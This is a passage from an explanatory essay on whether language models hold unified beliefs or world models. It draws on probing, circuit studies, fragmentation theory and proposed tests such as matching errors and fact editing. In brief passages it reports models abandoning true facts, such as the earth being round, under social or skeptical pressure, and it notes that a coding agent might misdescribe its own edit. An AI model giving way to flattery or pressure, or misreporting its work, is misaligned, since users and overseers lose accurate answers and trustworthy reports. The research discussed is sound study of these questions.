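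The researcher should repeat this experiment many times, because even effective interventions sometimes fail. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France. They measured how easily they could decode each answer from the model's activations while it reasoned. When they strengthened one answer internally, the model's final answer followed in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases.

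Experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also show why the strongest internal state need not be a belief. With no misleading claim in the prompt, Paris led New York in Gemma 3 27B by a median of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt attributed the claim about New York to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, New York led by 0.40. The sentence "New York is a city" only reduced Paris's lead to 0.34, so the shift came mostly from the claim rather than the name. But they define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. A model following an instruction to treat the user as the authority could have New York in the lead throughout and still take Paris to be the capital.

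The probe might instead have classified the sentence as true in the first two chats and as false in the third. The internal readings would then match the answers, so the third answer would be less likely to be a slip in wording. But the researcher would still have the same conflict, because the three instances of the model would not all represent the bridge the same way.

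## Whether belief can be attributed without a unified world model

If the model represents the bridge differently from one chat to the next, its answers may not describe a single picture of the bridge. Most methods of combining answers assume that they do. Supervaluation, for instance, treats the answers to prompts 1, 2 and 3 in the bridge record as three ways of filling in one incomplete picture.

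The model may have no unified picture of the world. One prompt might bring out a sentence memorized from a guidebook, another an association between iron and the nineteenth century, and a third a guess based on the style of the question. If these mechanisms are unconnected, a claim that is true on every reading may reflect only a chance agreement among them.

This objection is often stated in terms of a world model, an internal representation of how things are that a system uses across many tasks. A system with a unified world model would use the same representation of the bridge to answer a quiz, fill in a timeline and plan a tour.

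### What a shared state adds to agreement

Suppose two guidebooks by different authors both list a museum as closed on Mondays. Their agreement is good evidence that it is, but if one publisher corrects its book, the other book will still list Monday. Now suppose one person tells two friends that the museum closes on Mondays. If she is wrong, she misleads both, and once she learns the right day she can correct both.

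If a single state produces a model's answers, its mistakes should match and its answers should change together. Agreement alone shows neither, and some agreement will occur by chance. If three unconnected mechanisms answered yes or no at random, all three would affirm about one claim in eight. Out of 80 claims, supervaluation would attribute about 10 beliefs to the model, and a fourth random mechanism would reject about half of them. Real mechanisms agree much more often because they learn from text about the same world, so their agreement is evidence that the claim is true, not that a single state in the model represents it.

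The methods depend on the single-state assumption to different degrees:

| Method | Does it assume one state? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supervaluation | Yes | It treats each prompt's answers as a way of completing the same picture |
| Majority voting | Yes | It treats minority answers as errors in measuring one thing |
| Repair | Yes | It overrules answers for contradicting others, which makes little sense if they come from different believers |
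| Subvaluation | No | Jaśkowski designed its logic for discussions among several speakers |
| Four-valued logic | No | It records what one or more sources have supplied |
| Fitting one credence to all behavior | It tests the assumption | Its predictions fail if nothing connects the answers |
| Reading a probe | In part | A reading from a bare sentence reveals what guides other tasks only if they use the same state |

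The objection is weaker against dispositionalism, which holds that belief is a pattern of behavior, whatever produces it. But the pattern still has to exist, and it is less likely to hold across tasks if unconnected mechanisms produce the behavior.

### Mistakes that persist and mistakes that don't

Consistent mistakes are better evidence of a shared state than consistent correct answers, because correct answers agree with each other however the model arrives at them. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) therefore measured how consistent GPT-4o's mistakes were across different prompts. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they changed the wording or the language, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often produced inconsistent results. They conclude that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect "a single universal world model".

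The first result is evidence against the crudest version of the objection, that each answer depends only on the exact words of the prompt. The second has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o might have separate stores of information for different tasks, or it might have one store that it uses badly in some of them. For example, a model that has stored 1885 as the year a bridge opened but subtracts wrongly will give an age that doesn't fit that year.

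GPT-4o is now an old model, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability. However, their 16 prompts all asked how likely the same event was or what to do about it, so their results are weak evidence about tasks that have less in common. In the survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues report that the leading models they reviewed had trouble staying consistent across tasks and subjects.

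### Knowing that bananas are yellow

A well-known example of disunity comes from Anthropic's study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether a banana is yellow (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Transformer Circuits Thread). The model correctly answered yes when the prompt gave the color as yellow and no when the prompt gave it as red.

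The researchers found that some of the model's attention heads became active when the color stated in the prompt fitted a banana, and others when it didn't. They called these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in these heads' input made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the answer changed from yes to no.

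The same heads helped check sums. Given 18 + 5 = 23, the model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first adding 18 and 5. People take similar shortcuts, such as rejecting 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports on an MIT Technology Review interview with Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic. Claude has one mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow and another for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compares asking what Claude really thinks to asking why a book says on page 5 that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. In his view, both questions wrongly assume a single opinion.

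The experiments don't establish that the two mechanisms are unconnected, which is how The Decoder described them. Both kinds of head compared the stated color with features on the word "banana", so confirming and rejecting a color used some of the same information. Haiku only had to judge a color given in the prompt, so the experiments don't show whether naming a banana's color uses that information too. Two mechanisms that use the same stored information could give different answers because one is less reliable, and it would still make sense to ask what information is stored.

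When a probe classifies statements more accurately than a model's own answers do, separate mechanisms make it risky to draw the common conclusion that the model knows more than its answers show. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, argues that the difference more likely comes from separate routes to a prediction, which are not equally well calibrated.

### A city map with impossible streets

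A model can also perform well on a task without an accurate picture of what the task is about. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* describes experiments by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on models of the kind that underlies chatbots. One model learned from sequences of turns to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions became much worse when drivers had to take detours.

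Their tests use an idea from the theory of formal languages. Two routes that end at the same corner, facing the same way, should allow the same turns afterwards. If the model allows a left turn after one route but not the other, it doesn't represent the corner as one place. Routes that end at different corners should eventually lead to different predictions, even if the next turn is the same. The models often failed this second test because they grouped together situations with similar next moves.

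A model trained only on one city's directions may be a poor guide to one trained on most of the internet. But the experiment shows that a high score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of a single map, because a patchwork of local rules can produce the same score. A high score on an ordinary quiz about bridges is weak evidence for the same reason.

Evidence about general-purpose models is mixed. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested models on pulley problems and raised the possibility that the models form internal representations of the pulleys that are uncoupled from their explicit reasoning. Newer models can write a world model out as a program, though such a program is not the same thing as a structure inside the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always produced working programs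 for open-ended situations. For games, only 28 of the 134 valid programs from all the models tested had exactly the right structure.

### Core beliefs

Some beliefs support many others. Someone who stopped believing that the earth is round would have to revise much of astronomy and navigation, while someone who stopped believing that a friend lives in Germany would have to change little else. Sokol and colleagues asked whether language models resist giving up such core beliefs. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 by trying to persuade them to reject five facts, including that the earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4.

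The challenges offered no evidence against the facts. Some appealed to friendship, for example by telling the model that partners must trust each other. Others argued that the model cannot really know anything, since it only repeats patterns in its training data. Every model from October eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with them, but they too gave way to skeptical arguments. They conceded a general point about their own knowledge and then applied it to the particular fact. None kept affirming the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, as a person might.

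Sokol and colleagues used a lenient standard when summarizing their results, counting a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model that gave way at that turn in only 20% of runs would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five. They also didn't put people through the same conversations or test whether the models gave up minor facts even more easily.

Even with better controls, the experiment would be evidence about stability more than unity. Someone who is too easily persuaded may still have a single picture of the world, which changes as a whole. After GPT-4o accepted that the earth is flat, its answers described ships receding into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon, and the sun moving overhead like a lamp. We would not expect its answers about ships and daylight to change to fit a flat earth if they were wholly unconnected, although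 a good storyteller can also make such details fit without believing them.

### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

Fragmentation is the view that one believer can hold several separate bodies of belief, each used on different occasions. Its proponents accept much of the evidence of disunity but deny that a system needs a single body of belief to have beliefs.

Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* retells the best-known example of inconsistent beliefs, from David Lewis's "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan imagines how someone who held them would behave. Such a person would point along the track if asked on the train which way is north, but across the street if asked on Nassau Street. They would never act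 as though Princeton had an impossible geometry, and it isn't clear what acting that way would involve.

Lewis is therefore better described as having two consistent maps, one he used on the street and the other on the train, than as having one inconsistent map. He wrote of his whole body of belief that "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's comparison of such a believer to someone who steers by different pages of an atlas at different times.

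A full description has to include which page the believer uses when. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo provide this with access tables, which pair each set of circumstances with the information available in them. Suppose that further tests on the bridge gave this result:

| Kind of task | Information the model uses |
|---|---|
| Timelines, guidebooks and history questions | The bridge opened in 1885 |
| Load calculations and repair plans | The bridge opened in 1925 |

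A researcher can use the table to predict that the model will put the bridge before 1900 in a new history lesson and after 1900 in a new inspection report. The researcher can also apply the earlier methods of supervaluation or voting to each row separately, because answers within one row can be ways of making the same state precise. Beliefs in different rows may not combine, just as a model under subvaluation can believe two claims without believing their conjunction.

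Fragmentation also explains why stored information can't always be retrieved. Egan's Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes at once. No single credence explains both replies. The case is similar for the model that had learned a sentence about Valentina Tereshkova but couldn't name the first woman in space.

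Different bodies of belief can be active at the same time. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the approach in the 1980s alongside Lewis, described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain strategy. In Egan's version, the player gives his friends terrible advice while playing an excellent game himself. A table listing only places and times could not describe him, because his moves and his advice come from different bodies of belief. Similarly, a coding agent might edit a file correctly but describe the edit wrongly in the same reply.

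A person may update some bodies of belief on new information but not others. Egan describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. If people updated every body of belief on each piece of new information, their beliefs would gradually stop being fragmented, and it would be hard to see how they became fragmented in the first place.

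Fragmentation can be reasonable. Someone who forms some beliefs unreliably may do better to keep them away from the rest. Attention is also limited, and nobody needs a map of Baltimore while driving around New Brunswick. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an older forum post, makes a similar point about biologists, who use rules of thumb about hormones instead of calculating every chemical reaction. But it argues that people usually know which of their models applies, whereas a language model has "a bunch of fragments" and may switch between them without noticing.

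### Too many fragments

We can explain any behavior if we may posit as many fragments as we like. Elga and Rayo warn that if the circumstances in an access table are too specific, the table just lists what the subject did. Egan adds that there should be some possible behavior that would make it wrong to attribute beliefs at all.

Suppose a model affirms that the bridge opened before 1900 under 30 prompts and denies it under 30 others. A single credence of 0.5 predicts about half the answers correctly. Two bodies of belief, one for history and one for engineering, might predict 57 of the 60. Sixty bodies of belief, one for each prompt, fit all 60 answers but predict nothing about the sixty-first. Similarly, three bodies of belief would fit the first three prompts in the bridge record but would not predict the answer to a fifth.

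Egan mentions two ways to limit the number of fragments. One is to require each fragment to correspond to something in the system's architecture. The other is to apply the general standards of good interpretation, which favor simpler accounts. A researcher can apply both to a language model, by looking for internal differences between history prompts and engineering prompts and by scoring each account's predictions only on prompts it hasn't been fitted to. An extra fragment is justified if it improves those predictions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a second hidden number hardly improved predictions, so one body of belief was enough for those tasks.

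A believer that is fragmented enough becomes several believers. Egan imagines one agent who controls a body by day and another who controls it by night, and doubts that the boundary between one fragmented believer and several is easy to draw. For language models, this question overlaps with whether to attribute beliefs to weights, instances or personas. If each persona counts separately, what looks like a fragment of the weights may be a complete believer.

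### Whales, mammals and hair

Another reply is that people are inconsistent too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested people's consistency by asking each of 500 people one of four sets of three related questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Anyone who answers no, yes and yes has contradicted themselves.

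Across the four sets, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers when the question about whales' hair came before the facts that settle it, compared with 8% when the order was reversed. All participants could choose "I don't know", which made guesses less likely. They then saw their answers together and could change them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to make a change, and about 70% of all those who revised did so in a way that could remove an inconsistency.

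A second experiment compared these questions with ambiguous ones. For example, someone might agree that all ducks lay eggs, meaning every species of duck, and then deny that male ducks do. Sommer and Lombrozo asked people who revised their answers whether they had been wrong or had reinterpreted the question. They conclude that people's beliefs in the first experiment were inconsistent, not just their responses.

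They doubt that separate compartments of memory are needed to explain this. They think we should expect inconsistency by default, because nobody can check all their beliefs against each other. Even 50 beliefs form about 10^15 sets, and a contradiction may appear only when three beliefs are taken together, as in the whale example. People check only the beliefs that come to mind together. This account fits language models at least as well as it fits people. It could help explain why two of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested were less incoherent when related questions were asked in the same chat.

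The comparison with people shows only that inconsistency is compatible with belief. Most of the participants were consistent, and those who weren't often recognized a mistake when they saw it. A researcher could run the same test on a model by asking the three questions in separate chats and then presenting the answers together. Even if the model corrected itself, its weights would normally stay the same, so it might repeat the mistake in a new chat, whereas a person is more likely to remember the correction.

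### Whether models ought to be coherent

Calling a person's beliefs inconsistent is usually a criticism. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether this criticism applies to a language model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard. Something to which no such standard applies, such as a toaster, is arational.

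Hofweber and colleagues argue that a world model isn't enough for belief, because belief also depends on what the model's internal states are for. A false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are for predicting text. Such a model might build a world model because that helps, but if a simpler, inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text better, the inaccuracy wouldn't be a defect. Such a model also shouldn't be coherent, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions.

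Further training can change this if developers reward truthful answers, because the model's states then acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a camera to the model in the right way, or choosing training text for its truth, could do the same. Since truths never contradict each other, contradictory states in such a model can't all fulfill their function, and the norm of coherence applies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the rater believes is true instead of what is true.

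They also defend a measure of credence that Keeling and Street criticized, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. The measure excludes replies such as "I am quite sure" so that researchers can check separately whether the model's expressed confidence matches its credence. It works only for models that don't answer contrary to their beliefs.

The argument about coherence implies that contradiction is a fault in some models, but it doesn't prove that the contradictory states belong to one believer. Two honest witnesses who disagree are both trying to tell the truth, and at least one is wrong, but neither is irrational. If a model's answers about history and engineering came from mechanisms as separate as two witnesses, each mechanism could aim at truth, and their answers could conflict without making the model as a whole irrational. Under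 the definition of belief used here, whether a state is a belief depends on whether it guides what the system says and does, not on the function training gave it, so a model trained only to predict text could have beliefs.

### Local belief and no belief

A system may not need a world model that covers everything to have beliefs. A belief about the bridge depends on whether one state guides the model's answers about the bridge and the obvious conclusions it draws from them. The New York directions model could have represented one neighborhood correctly even though its map of the whole city was impossible. Similarly, a language model could have beliefs about Paris but none about manganese.

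A belief can't be confined to a single sentence, though. If a model affirms that the bridge opened in 1885 but can't tell whether that was before 1900, it is hard to say that the model has a view about when the bridge opened. To believe something, a model must also accept at least the other claims that anyone who understood that belief would accept.

Batson's comparison suggests a more drastic reply, which is to stop talking about a model's beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues observe that we can learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, without supposing that either knows anything. Someone who only wants to describe a model's outputs could likewise report that it gives 1885 under history prompts and 1925 under engineering prompts, without attributing any belief to it.

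Unlike a book, a language model answers questions its makers never considered and chooses an action when the consequences of an error change. An observer who attributes a credence to a capable model can often predict what it will do. If we gave up the word "belief", we would need another explanation for why those predictions succeed, and we would lose the usual way of distinguishing a lie from a mistake. Dropping the word makes more sense for particular claims on which no attribution, fragmented or unified, helps predict anything.

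### Matching errors

A test based on Wolfram and Schein's method could distinguish whether a model's answers come from one shared state or several sources. A researcher might ask a model for the opening dates of 200 bridges and, in other chats, have it fill in maintenance forms that require each bridge's age. Suppose the model gets 40 bridges wrong in each task. If the errors were unrelated, it should get about 8 bridges (200 × 0.2 × 0.2) wrong in both tasks. If every error came from a stored date that both tasks use, the number should be close to 40.

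A number in between would be hard to interpret, because obscure bridges are difficult for any mechanism. The researcher should also check whether the errors match in detail. If the model dates an 1885 bridge to 1925, and a shared state produces both answers, the age it gives should be 40 years too low. Unrelated errors would rarely be the same size.

In *muddles about models*, Marcus (2023) reports a similar suggestion by the computer scientist Ernie Davis. Researchers had used a model's activations to plot the locations of cities, and some North American cities appeared in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis doubted that the model used this map much for anything else. If it did, its answers about distances should contain matching errors. For example, it should underestimate the distance to Lisbon from a city plotted too far east. Correct distances would suggest either that the model calculates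 them some other way or that the researchers' method of reading the activations had misplaced the cities.

Matching errors can also have a common cause outside the model. A website that gives the wrong date for a bridge may also give the wrong age, and two separate mechanisms in the model could each have learned one of these errors from it. The test is stronger when the second task needs a conclusion that is unlikely to appear in any training text, such as whether the bridge is older than a small school nearby.

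### Whether an edited fact spreads

A researcher can avoid this problem by changing something the model has learned and checking which of its other answers change. If one state guides every answer about the bridge, changing the bridge's date from 1885 to 1925 should also change its age on the maintenance form and its place on a timeline. The model's answers about other bridges should stay the same.

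The experiments in *Believe It or Not* came close to testing whether a new belief spreads to its consequences, since models trained on documents with a false fact then used it in new tasks. But 40,000 documents can spell out many consequences of a claim, and a model could learn each one separately. A stricter test would leave some consequences out of every document and cover only those. It would also include trials with and without written reasoning, to check whether the model misses a consequence only because it fails to work it out.

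The two tests are more informative together:

| Do errors match across tasks? | Does an edit spread? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One shared state |
| Yes | No | Separate sources that learned the same mistake, or an edit that changed only one copy of the fact |
| No | Yes | One shared state that some tasks use unreliably |
| No | No | Separate sources |

A partial spread would also be informative. If the edit changes the timeline and the guidebook entry but not the load calculation or the repair plan, the researcher has found a boundary between two bodies of belief without relying on the conflict that prompted the search. This is a reason to attribute only two fragments of belief to the model instead of adding one for every awkward answer. The researcher can then predict which tasks a second edit, to the material of the bridge, will affect before making it.
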